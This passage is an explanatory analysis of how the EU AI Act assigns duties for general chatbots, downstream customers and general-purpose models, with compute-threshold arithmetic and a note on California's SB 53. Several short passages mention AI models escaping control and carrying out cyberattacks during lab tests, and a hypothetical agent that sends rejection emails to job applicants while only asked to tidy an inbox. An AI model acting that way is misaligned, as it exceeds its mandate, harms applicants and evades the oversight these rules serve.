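Under this reading, a foreseeable use can become part of a system's intended purpose because the provider didn't exclude it. For example, anyone who sells a general chatbot can foresee that some employers will use it to rank applicants. An employer who does so is misusing the system if the provider has properly excluded that use, but if the provider has said nothing, ranking applicants becomes part of the intended purpose. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons, another law firm, similarly reads the draft as expecting providers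 to document all intended and reasonably foreseeable uses.

A provider's silence about a use is weak evidence that it intends that use, and other parts of the draft are more cautious. In a note on recruitment, for example, the European Commission writes that software for evaluating business tenders does not become high-risk just because it could in theory evaluate a self-employed person's offer. The difference may be that the tender software has a stated purpose, while the provider of a general chatbot invites customers to find their own uses for it.

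DLA Piper says paragraph 12 in effect creates a presumption that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes, unless the provider has taken clear steps to exclude them. The firm also suggests that the user defines the purpose of a multi-purpose system. That is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which refers to the provider's intention. However, a user who uses a system for a high-risk purpose may take on a provider's duties under Article 25.

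### A general chatbot and its usage policy

A company might sell a chatbot as an assistant for any task at work, on a website that shows it drafting emails, summarising reports and comparing CVs. Under paragraph 12 this is a high-risk system, because the company promotes a use on the Annex III list. Deleting the CV example would not be enough to change that, because the company would still be presenting the chatbot as suitable for everything. Also banning recruitment in the terms of service would not work either if the company kept a sales brochure for personnel departments. To avoid high-risk classification, it would need to exclude recruitment in its manual, contracts and advertising, and do the same for marking exams, scoring borrowers and every other listed use that the chatbot could foreseeably perform.

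Existing usage policies were not written with the EU's high-risk rules in mind. OpenAI's policy of October 2025 bars people from using its services to provide tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. This restriction mostly covers roles that Annex III does not list as high-risk. Private legal advice and talk therapy, for example, are usually not on the list. Shortlisting job applicants is on it, but requires no licence, so the restriction does not cover it.

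The same policy also bars customers from automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as employment, education and credit without human review. This restriction comes much closer to covering the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. However, an employer may still use the system to rank applicants if a person reviews the ranking, and the Commission does not accept that human involvement changes a system's purpose. An employer could therefore comply fully with OpenAI's policy while using the system for a high-risk purpose. The policy shows that OpenAI does not offer its chatbot as an unsupervised doctor or recruiter, but it does not exclude all high-risk uses.

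The draft's clearest example of a sufficient limit concerns elections. Annex III covers systems whose purpose is to influence how people vote. The European Commission would leave out a general-purpose system with sufficient safeguards, such as a chatbot that tells users it cannot give voting advice, or one that gives only neutral facts about parties and procedures. EPD's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026), a comment from a civil-society group, observes that this part of the draft depends on intention, so nobody has to show that the system changed any votes. In this example, the provider's intention is visible in how the chatbot behaves as well as in what the company has written about it.

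That approach is harder to apply to recruitment. A chatbot can refuse every request for voting advice, but if someone pastes in two CVs and asks which is stronger, the request may not show whether the person is an employer, a careers adviser or a student comparing two drafts. Refusing all such requests would block many uses that are not high-risk.

Paragraph 12 also has an odd result for the clinic whose staff ask a general assistant for diagnoses and doses. The assistant could well be high-risk, but the reason would be that it can rank job applicants or mark exams. Its provider might then test mainly for unfair hiring, which would do little for the clinic's patients.

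### Does the draft abolish general-purpose systems?

In July 2026, the Business Software Alliance (BSA), which represents companies that sell software to other businesses, argued in its response to the Commission, *Stakeholder consultation on the Draft Guidelines* (2026), that paragraphs 11, 12 and 90 together "effectively eliminate" the category of general-purpose AI systems. Paragraph 11 calls for a description of every context of use, and paragraph 12 treats broad descriptions as high-risk purposes. Paragraph 90 denies the Article 6(3) exemption to components of complex or agentic systems that materially influence a decision. A general assistant classified as high-risk because of its marketing would therefore have trouble qualifying for the exemption.

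BSA wants the Commission to give weight to contracts and acceptable-use policies that restrict high-risk uses, and to give examples of restrictions that are consistent enough. It would also exempt any system whose provider presents it as general-purpose and makes clear that it was not specifically designed for high-risk uses. Responsibility would then pass under Article 25 to the customer who chose such a use. BSA argues that the provider may not control, or even know, what customers do with the system.

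Part of this objection is persuasive. Article 25 refers to general-purpose systems that are not high-risk until somebody changes their purpose, so the legislators evidently expected such systems to exist. If nearly every general chatbot were high-risk from the start, that provision would apply in far fewer cases. But the word "eliminate" is too strong. A system can be both general-purpose and high-risk, and a provider can still keep its system out of the high-risk category by restricting it. BSA's own proposal would cover too few systems, since almost any provider could write that its chatbot was not specifically designed for recruitment and still sell it to recruiters.

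Abeldantas similarly replies that paragraph 12 does not make every capable model high-risk, because a provider can avoid that classification by genuinely limiting the high-risk uses. On this view, a provider can comply for the high-risk parts, comply for the whole system, or build a version that excludes those uses. It cannot sell an unrestricted system and skip the duties. Abeldantas adds that developers already train their models to refuse requests for help with bombs and biological weapons, so they cannot plausibly claim to be unable to restrict the models.

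This comparison is limited, because refusals sometimes fail and a request for a biological weapon is much easier to recognise than a request to compare two CVs. The reply is stronger as an argument about marketing. A company may not be able to stop every customer from ranking applicants, but it decides whether to advertise to personnel departments. DLA Piper notes that many providers advertise their general products for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions. Such providers have little reason to be surprised if the high-risk rules apply to them.

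### Can words alone meet or avoid the trigger?

A provider's description of its system can be enough to make it high-risk. If a startup advertises its chatbot as a recruiter, the high-risk duties apply even if the chatbot recruits badly and no employer ever uses it. This helps regulators because they can classify the system from its advertisement without testing the model.

It is less clear whether a provider can avoid the high-risk category by words alone. A single sentence in the terms of service is not enough. But paragraph 12 requires the provider to describe the limits coherently in all its materials, and does not expressly require the chatbot to refuse anything. A provider could therefore exclude recruitment in every document it publishes, still let the chatbot rank applicants, and argue that it has met the test. Abeldantas would require an actual restriction in the product, and the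 election example supports that reading. The Commission could settle the matter by stating in the final version whether a system's behaviour counts as evidence of its purpose in every area or only in elections.

A company that excludes recruitment in all its materials gives up selling to recruiters, so a consistent exclusion is better evidence of its intended purpose than a disclaimer that nobody reads. But a provider loses little if its customers already know what the chatbot can do. They will go on using it for recruitment without an advertisement, and the provider will have moved the duties to them by editing its documents.

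### When the duties apply

None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for products under Annex I. The Council of the EU gave the amendment its final approval in June 2026, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported.

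One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. The law presumes that a provider who follows the official standards has met the corresponding duties, so without them providers have to work out for themselves how to meet those duties. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

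Older systems may be exempt for longer. The European Commission says that, under Article 111, the rules apply to a high-risk system that was on the market before 2 August 2026 only if its design later changes significantly. Systems that public authorities use have a separate deadline of August 2030. BSA argues that the cut-off should move to 2 December 2027 to match the new start date, which would extend this exemption to products released in the intervening sixteen months. Because providers revise chatbots all the time, whether the rules cover an older chatbot would then depend largely on what counts as a significant change.

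The consultation on the draft guidelines closed on 23 July 2026. Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year, but the German law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte writes in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that there is no formal timetable. The Commission appears not to have adopted the final version by early December 2026, so paragraph 12 could still change.

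### The duty to disclose that it is an AI

Whatever role a system plays, Article 50 already requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from the circumstances. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, and the amendments did not postpone it (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). However, providers of older systems that generate text, images or sound were given until 2 December 2026 to meet a related duty to mark their output as artificial.

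The disclosure duty covers much of what Annex III leaves out. A company that sells a psychiatric assistant must disclose that the assistant is an AI, even if it is not high-risk. Disclosure matters most for a shared character with a human name and an invented medical degree, since a stranger could easily take it for a real doctor. Someone who has just asked a general chatbot to act as their psychiatrist presumably knows it is an AI. But the duty does not require the provider to show that the AI's advice is any good.

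## Duties that follow from a change of purpose downstream

A provider that excludes recruitment from all its materials may still have customers who use its chatbot to rank job applicants. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, such a customer can become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties that the original provider avoided. Legislators postponed the part of the Act that contains Article 25, so nobody will become a provider in this way before December 2027.

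### Three ways to become a provider

Article 25(1) applies to distributors, importers, deployers and other third parties. As the European Commission summarises it in the draft guidelines, any of them may take on a provider's duties by:

- putting their own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market, although a contract can allocate the duties differently (point (a));
- substantially modifying a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards (point (b)); or
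- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk (point (c)).

A hospital group that put its own logo on another company's emergency triage chatbot would come under point (a), even if it changed nothing else.

Point (b) depends on the conformity assessment, which a high-risk system must pass before it goes on the market. A modification is substantial if it was not foreseen in that assessment and either affects the system's compliance or changes the purpose for which it was assessed. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to choose employees for promotion, feeds in attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that judges applicants' videos. Schnurr thinks this is likely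 to be a substantial modification if the original assessment did not cover it. The retailer would then be the provider and need a new assessment. Schnurr is less sure about smaller changes, such as using the tool for every job the retailer advertises, or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings. If the vendor had the tool assessed for a wide range of uses at the start, its customers would have less to reassess.

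Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include regulators, companies and universities. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the members that gave the series support or input. Schnurr alone is responsible for the conclusions, but Microsoft sells general assistants to employers, so it has a stake in the rules on when an employer takes over a provider's duties.

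### A new purpose without a technical change

In Schnurr's clearest case under point (c), a company licenses a general chat system that is not on the market as a high-risk system. It builds a tool that sends the system a job description, a batch of CVs and a prompt template, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons for each candidate. Schnurr concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not altered the chat system or retrained the model inside it, because it has given the system a new purpose, recruitment, that is on the Annex III list.

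A law that looked for altered code or weights would miss most of the roles that a general-purpose model takes on. Because only the purpose counts, a company can also do a great deal of technical work on a chatbot without becoming a high-risk provider, as long as the purpose stays off the list. (Further training of the model can bring other duties, which depend on the model's capability.)

A company that sells a recruiting tool under its own name would probably be its provider anyway, under the Act's ordinary definition. Point (c) matters more to a business that uses a general system internally and has never thought of itself as a maker of anything. For example, if a clinic's receptionists use a general assistant to sort emergency messages by urgency, the clinic may have become the provider of a high-risk triage system. If its psychiatrists ask the same assistant for diagnoses, they may well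 be taking a greater risk, but Annex III does not cover that use, and point (c) applies only if the assistant has become a medical device of the kind that needs outside assessment.

### Staff who change the purpose bit by bit

In another of Schnurr's cases, an employer builds nothing but licenses the chat system as a general assistant for all its employees. Personnel staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some ask it to systematically compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the employer a provider.

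Summarising a CV looks like preparation for a human assessment, which Article 6(3) can exempt. Systematically comparing CVs looks much more like evaluating candidates, and the Commission does not accept that a human decision at the end changes that. The comparison may also be profiling, which would rule out the exemption. But even if it is a high-risk use, it is hard to say who changed the system's purpose. An employer that sends every recruiter a standard comparison prompt has clearly decided to use the system that way, but a recruiter who pastes in two CVs has hardly made that decision on the employer's behalf. Many offices will be somewhere in between, with recruiters sharing a few useful prompts and a manager who knows about them.

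Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers, contrary to the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. A medium-sized employer would have to document, test and register a chatbot that it did not build and cannot inspect. This objection is serious, but a high threshold also has drawbacks. An applicant ranked lower because of a bad comparison is harmed just as much when the prompt is not in a company manual. An employer could also avoid the duties by deliberately putting nothing in writing.

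In Schnurr's example, university teachers use the assistant to draft assignments and exam questions, and to produce sample solutions that they use when marking students' answers by hand. Annex III covers systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Writing a question does not evaluate anybody, so drafting alone should probably not make the university a provider. It is less clear whether producing sample solutions should, because an error in one could lead teachers to mark down every student who got the answer right. If the teachers pasted in students' answers and asked the assistant for grades, Annex III would clearly cover that use.

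These cases are difficult partly because a general assistant that was not high-risk never had a conformity assessment to compare the new use with. When the retailer changed its recruiting tool, an authority could check which jobs, data and functions the assessment covered. For the assistant, the authority has only the provider's description of what it is for, and if that was "any task at work", comparing CVs is arguably not a change of purpose.

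Schnurr concludes that the rules on substantial modification cannot work the same way for general-purpose systems, and wants guidance on high-risk uses that develop gradually through staff's everyday actions. For systems that are already high-risk, Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates add up to a substantial modification. An employer could similarly review each year what its staff use a general assistant for.

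### Agents that drift into a high-risk task

In the last version of Schnurr's case, the provider enables the chat system to plan and use other software, and a business connects it to its internal systems. The resulting agent might then contribute to a high-risk purpose, although nobody deployed it for that. Suppose a manager tells it to clear a shared inbox. It finds forty job applications, sorts them by apparent quality and sends rejections to the bottom thirty. A tool built to do this would clearly be high-risk.

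As Schnurr observes, point (c) fits poorly here because it assumes that someone chose to use the system for a new purpose. The manager only wanted a tidy inbox, and the provider may not have known that the business kept applications there. The Commission's plan to classify linked agents as a single system does not settle who is responsible for a purpose that nobody chose.

It seems reasonable to place responsibility first on the business, which decided what files and accounts the agent could reach and could have required approval before the agent wrote to anyone. But the provider determined how freely the agent interprets an instruction, and only the provider can change that for all its customers. Schnurr leaves open how to divide responsibility between them.

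Chains of separate systems raise a similar problem. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system scores patients' risk before surgery, another uses the score to suggest anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The company behind the risk score recalibrates it to be more accurate for elderly patients, following a plan it had declared in advance. The alarm system may now perform worse, because its provider validated it with the old scores. Perhaps none of the systems has undergone a substantial modification, yet the risk to patients has changed.

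### What the original provider must hand over

When a customer becomes the new provider, Article 25(2) releases the original provider from that role for the system in question but requires it to help. In June 2026, Schnurr noted that the extent of this help was still undetermined, including which documents and what kind of technical access the new provider could expect. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendment that also postponed the high-risk rules, answered part of this a month later. Where relevant, the original provider's help must include:

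- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance with Article 16, which sets out a high-risk provider's duties;
- information about known limitations and failure modes; and
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

This could help a small company with a recruiting tool. If the chat system's provider knows, for instance, that the system overrates applicants who write fluently, the company can correct for that without having to discover it. The duty therefore addresses part of the problem that Wang and colleagues described, in which the downstream business knows how the model is used but not the model itself.

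However, under the adopted text, the original provider can avoid the duty in Article 25(2) by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. A customer that ignores this ban still becomes the provider, but has no right to help under that paragraph. This is fair enough between the two companies, but it is bad for the job applicants, because the company responsible for protecting them may know very little about the model.

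The exception cancels the whole paragraph, including the sentence that releases the original provider. Read literally, it would leave a provider that bans high-risk uses as a provider of the changed system, alongside its customer. The legislators probably did not intend this, because the rest of the exception mentions only cooperation and documentation.

An original provider that clearly bans high-risk uses may still have duties when a customer ignores the ban. Article 25(4) covers anyone who supplies a system, model, tool, service, component or process for a high-risk system. The supplier and the high-risk provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The European Parliament and Council exempted tools and components that are publicly available under a free and open-source licence, but not general-purpose models. They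 included no exception for a supplier that has banned high-risk uses, although Schnurr had pointed out the gap in June. A chat system's provider might therefore have no duties to a recruiting company under Article 25(2) but still have to sign an agreement with it under Article 25(4), supporting a use that the provider's own terms prohibit.

Schnurr finds no direct duty on a customer to tell the original provider that it has changed a system's purpose, although the customer must register a high-risk system in the EU database. A provider with many customers who use its system over the internet may never notice the change. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), which introduces Schnurr's work, adds that a high-risk provider may be unable to identify all its suppliers, let alone sign contracts with them. It proposes passing information through existing contracts, using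 template terms from the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Companies would disclose the most sensitive material only to regulators.

### When a ban counts

Article 25(2) requires a provider's ban on high-risk uses to be clear. Paragraph 12 of the draft guidelines is stricter, because a ban in the terms of service does not prevent high-risk classification if the provider's wider presentation promotes those uses.

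A chatbot company might forbid recruitment in its terms while its website shows the chatbot comparing CVs. The ban might be clear enough for Article 25(2), but under paragraph 12 the chatbot was high-risk from the start. Point (c) covers only systems that were not already high-risk, so an employer who uses the chatbot to rank applicants remains a deployer. The chatbot company has all the provider's duties despite its ban.

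If the company instead excludes every high-risk use consistently, the chatbot is not high-risk, and an employer who ranks applicants with it becomes the provider. But the company's ban is then almost certainly clear enough that it owes the employer no help under Article 25(2). The duty to help would therefore have little effect on general-purpose systems, because a provider either keeps the high-risk duties itself or excludes high-risk uses and need not help whoever takes those duties over. The duty to help would matter mainly for narrower products, such as an interview scheduler whose provider never mentioned ranking and whose customer turns it into a ranking tool.

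The employer may not know whether it is a deployer or a provider, because that depends on the chatbot company's brochures and contracts, which the employer did not write and the company can revise. Schnurr wants guidance on where a ban must appear and whether the provider must back it up with technical safeguards. The simplest answer would be to use one test for both rules, so that a ban too weak to keep a system out of the high-risk category would not excuse its provider from helping either.

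In a footnote to the draft, the European Commission promises separate guidelines on Article 25. These will cover responsibilities along the value chain, meaning the companies that supply, adapt and use a system, and give more detail on all three ways of becoming a provider. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* also lists planned guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE wrote in June 2026 that the AI Office was working on the rules, but the Commission appears not to have published either set of guidelines by early December. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported on 24 November that the Commission had issued a draft template for assessing effects on fundamental rights, but did not mention guidelines on the value chain. It also reported that the Act's Advisory Forum had discussed AI agents as one possible subject for its future advice, so an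 answer on drifting agents may not come soon.

### Users who are not in business

Article 25 is harder to apply when the person who changes the purpose is an amateur. Suppose a hobbyist publishes a character on a platform that sorts messages from people in a mental health crisis by urgency, arguably an Annex III use. Strangers rely on the character, so the use no longer looks purely personal. But placing a system on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays, and a hobbyist who earns nothing may not be engaged in one. The platform is clearly a business and can delete the character, but it did not choose the purpose. It is uncertain which of them, if either, would be the provider.

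Someone who asks a general chatbot at home to be their psychiatrist is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use. Article 25(1) also mentions other third parties, but including the patient among them would be perverse, since the patient would then owe a risk assessment and a conformity check for their own conversation. Private talk therapy is usually not on the high-risk list anyway. The request therefore transfers no duties to anyone. The chatbot's provider keeps its existing duties, and if it has properly excluded high-risk uses, the Act's rules on systems may require little more than disclosing that the chatbot is an AI.

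Few people would want the law to supervise what a patient types at home, but the exclusion for personal use is harder to defend when a private user is judging somebody else. Parents who ask a chatbot to rank five babysitters' applications are doing much the same as a recruiter, but they are probably acting in a personal capacity. If the chatbot ranked a babysitter last because of her foreign name, she would have no provider to hold responsible under Article 25, whereas a shop's job applicant treated the same way might have one.

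## Duties that follow from a model's general capability

The AI Act's high-risk rules depend on the purpose a provider states for its system, or on a new purpose a customer gives it. Chapter V instead places duties on whoever puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, regardless of what customers use it for. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, and legislators left them in place when they postponed the high-risk rules.

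### Which models count as general-purpose

Article 3(63) requires a general-purpose model to show "significant generality" and handle a wide range of tasks. The definition excludes models that a developer uses only for research, development or prototyping before release.

A company has no obvious way to measure significant generality, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a numerical threshold. They treat a model as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10^23 operations to train it and it can generate language, or make images or video from text. The Commission chose 10^23 because developers typically use about that many operations to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data.

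The compute threshold is only a guide. A model trained with 10^24 operations purely to transcribe speech exceeds the threshold and produces text, but the European Commission would not count it as a general-purpose model because it does only one job. A model below the threshold that competently does many different jobs would count. The guidelines are not binding, though the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

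The duties apply whether the provider offers its model as a download, sells businesses access to it over the internet, or uses it in its own chatbot. OpenAI, for example, has duties for its models in addition to any duties for ChatGPT. A website that only hosts someone else's model does not become its provider.

### What every model provider owes

*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires the provider of a general-purpose model to:

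- keep documentation of how it trained and tested the model, which the authorities can ask to see;
- give businesses that want to build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for owners who have reserved their rights; and
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

The duty to inform other businesses matters most to a startup that wants to sell a psychiatric assistant. A developer can avoid the duty to help under Article 25(2) by banning high-risk uses, but Article 53 contains no such exception. If the developer sends nothing useful, the startup can complain to the Commission, which opened a *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) two days before its enforcement powers began. But the developer only has to explain the model in general.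 If it never tested the model on conversations with depressed patients, it may have little to tell the startup about how the model handles them.

The duties to document the model and inform businesses do not apply to models under a free and open-source licence, provided the developer publishes the weights and information on the model's design and use. The European Commission interprets this exemption narrowly, excluding licences that allow only research or require a separate agreement above a certain number of users. Developers of exempt models still need a copyright policy and a training summary. A startup that builds its AI psychiatrist on an exempt model can therefore inspect the weights, but may have no right to an explanation of them.

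### The second threshold

Chapter V is much stricter for models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, as published by the European Commission, a model belongs in this category if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or impact.

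A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of training a model with more than 10^25 operations, or of learning that it will. Because companies plan their computing well in advance, the notice may be due before training has finished. The developer can argue that its model is not among the most advanced and poses no systemic risk, but not that its safeguards have removed the risk. The Commission regards safeguards as a way of meeting the duties, so a developer that trains its model to refuse questions about nerve agents still has to assess what would happen if the refusals failed.

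### Working out the sum

Developers can estimate the number of operations before they start. For large language models of the standard kind, the guidelines accept this approximation:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of training operations, P is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. The six comes from adding the roughly two operations per parameter needed to process each token and the roughly four needed to work out how to adjust the parameters.

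Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, like the Llama model that encouraged suicidal thoughts in Lu and colleagues' staged conversation, and its developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24

That is 63 times the threshold for a general-purpose model, but only 63% of the threshold for presumed systemic risk. The developer would have the duties in Article 53, but not the stricter ones unless the Commission designated the model as posing systemic risk. A model of the same design trained on about 24 trillion tokens would exceed the systemic-risk threshold.

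The formula covers only the main part of the total. For the 10^25 threshold, the European Commission also counts the computing that a developer uses to generate private artificial training data, including data it throws away. The developer need not count safety tests, or failed experiments whose only use was what its engineers learned from them. Estimates may be off by up to 30%, so a developer could in good faith report 9.5 × 10^24 operations for a model that took 1.2 × 10^25.

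### What providers of the most advanced models must do

Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the models' development, release or use. They must report serious incidents without undue delay, and they must protect the models and the computers that hold them against theft and intrusion.

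This says little about how to do any of it. The detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and which providers may sign to show that they comply. Its Safety and Security chapter, according to *AI Act Documents*, commits signatories to write, apply and update a framework for keeping systemic risks acceptable. They have to identify risks, estimate how likely and how severe each one is, and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, they add safeguards and start again. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that every signatory must assess:

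- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- loss of human control over the model;
- cyberattacks; and
- harmful manipulation.

Signatories also agree to reporting deadlines. *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a commentary by the law firm BCLP, gives these as two days if a model has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

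Signing the Code is voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply whether or not a provider signs. Most of the relevant providers have signed, while Meta refused, as PPC Land reported in *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. A company that doesn't sign has to show by other means that it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with the Code's, and the Commission warns that such a company may get more requests for information. Signing can also reduce a fine.

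### Why giving a model a role does not trigger these duties

A business that changes somebody else's model might become the provider of a new one. The Act does not say when this happens, so the European Commission proposed another indicative threshold, under which a modifier becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. The Commission expects that much extra training to significantly change what the model can do or how dangerous it is. A Commission spokesperson said in The Stack's article *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* that smaller changes should not leave European companies "unduly burdened".

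For the model in the example, the threshold of a third of the original training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 operations, equivalent to training the same network on another 5 trillion tokens. By the same formula, a startup that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of therapy transcripts, perhaps 10,000 sessions, would use 4.2 × 10^19 operations, or one fifty-thousandth of the threshold.

If the startup does not know how much computing the original took and cannot estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 floating-point operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on about 80 billion more tokens would be enough to cross the lower threshold. Even then, the startup's duties would cover only its own changes, unless the original model had systemic risk, in which case the startup would also take on the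 Article 55 duties.

Prompting uses no training compute. The guidelines count operations that contribute to training, and a system prompt leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Running the model takes computing power, but that does not count, however long the prompt is or however many patients use it. Prompting a model to act as a psychiatrist therefore does not make anyone a model provider, whether they are a company selling the product, a clinic whose staff ask for diagnoses, a hobbyist publishing a character or a person typing a private request.

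If a developer has clearly excluded its model from the EU market, and a downstream company builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU anyway, the European Commission also treats that company as the model's provider. A startup in Dublin could then have to document a training process it never saw. It would have the same duty whether its product wrote poetry or acted as a psychiatrist.

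The one-third rule is weakest when a modification that takes little computing greatly changes what a model does. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is a small step compared with pretraining, and someone with the weights may be able to undo it with little computing. The guidelines could still cover such a change, because the underlying test is whether the change is significant and the one-third figure is only indicative. But a company that wanted to know whether the duties applied to it would look at the figure. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach it and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

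### Dangers in every use, and dangers in one

Chapter V suits the dangers that concern advocates of regulating models, because those dangers are present in every product that uses the model. For example, a model that can help someone plan a cyberattack may do so through a tutoring app as well as a general chatbot. The developer's duties also apply when someone privately asks a general chatbot for something dangerous.

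The EU AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to high-impact capabilities, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society that can spread through the value chain. A wrong diagnosis usually falls outside this definition. A model that tells a patient to stop taking lithium could seriously harm that patient, but a much weaker model could make the same mistake, and would probably make it more often. The same is true of a model that ranks women at the bottom of a shortlist. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) explicitly covers providers of models with systemic risk and excludes AI systems.

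The definition can arguably be read more widely, since it mentions public health and reach, and signatories to the Code have to look beyond the four listed risks for others to health, safety and fundamental rights. If one of the most advanced models gave the same bad advice to a million people, or made the same biased comparison for thousands of employers, the harm would be large and widespread. But the risk must also be specific to high-impact capabilities. An ordinary medical mistake almost certainly doesn't meet that requirement. Manipulation might, since a more capable model may be better at winning a lonely person's trust and keeping them away from a doctor.

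Incident reporting may reach further into everyday uses. The European Commission counts an incident or malfunction of a model as serious if it directly or indirectly leads to one of the events in the Act's definition for AI systems, which include a person's death or serious harm to their health. The provider of a model with systemic risk might therefore have to report a suicide that followed a chatbot's advice, even though it would not have had to test the chatbot as a therapist. But the provider would first have to learn of the death, and the family may never find out which company's model was behind the chatbot. The developer of the 70-billion-parameter model in the example has no duty to report incidents under Article 55.

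### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers had these duties for a year before the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider separately for refusing a request for information (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under *Article 93* (European Commission edition), the Commission may ask a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the sale of a model or recall the model. If the provider offers commitments to deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Detailed rules on evaluations and fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

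The AI Office prefers to start with technical discussions with providers, which a European Commission answer on its enforcement powers calls its "first tool of choice." The answer says the office may use its powers if these discussions are not sufficient. The office has limited staff to do more. Before the powers took effect, 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by Pour Demain, a policy group, for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

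The first cases concern cyberattacks that AI models carried out during testing in summer 2026. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026), citing a Euronews report, says that OpenAI and Anthropic had handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. That month, the Commission also called a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss models escaping control.

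The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December 2026. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that proceedings against both companies could begin in December or be delayed until January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

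Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in development. But Article 55 expressly includes risks from a model's development, and the guidelines treat it as the same model from the start of its main training run through to its use by customers. Together these make a fairly good argument that the Act applies if the developer later releases the model. If it never does, the Commission would have to show that the model was on the market in some other sense, for example because the company used it internally for work essential to a service it sells.

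These cases concern containment, security and hacking. Nobody has reported a Chapter V investigation into a model's medical advice or its treatment of job applicants.

### Thresholds and release controls in the United States

American states that regulate advanced models consider the company as well as the computing used in training. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and about sixteen times the total for the 70-billion-parameter model. The count includes later fine-tuning, but again not prompting. The heaviest duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

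California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and to report on new models when they release them. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office, normally within 15 days. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one where a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, for example through weapons, cyberattacks or a model that evades control. A chatbot that harmed 60 patients in 60 separate conversations would fall outside this definition because no single incident would be large enough.

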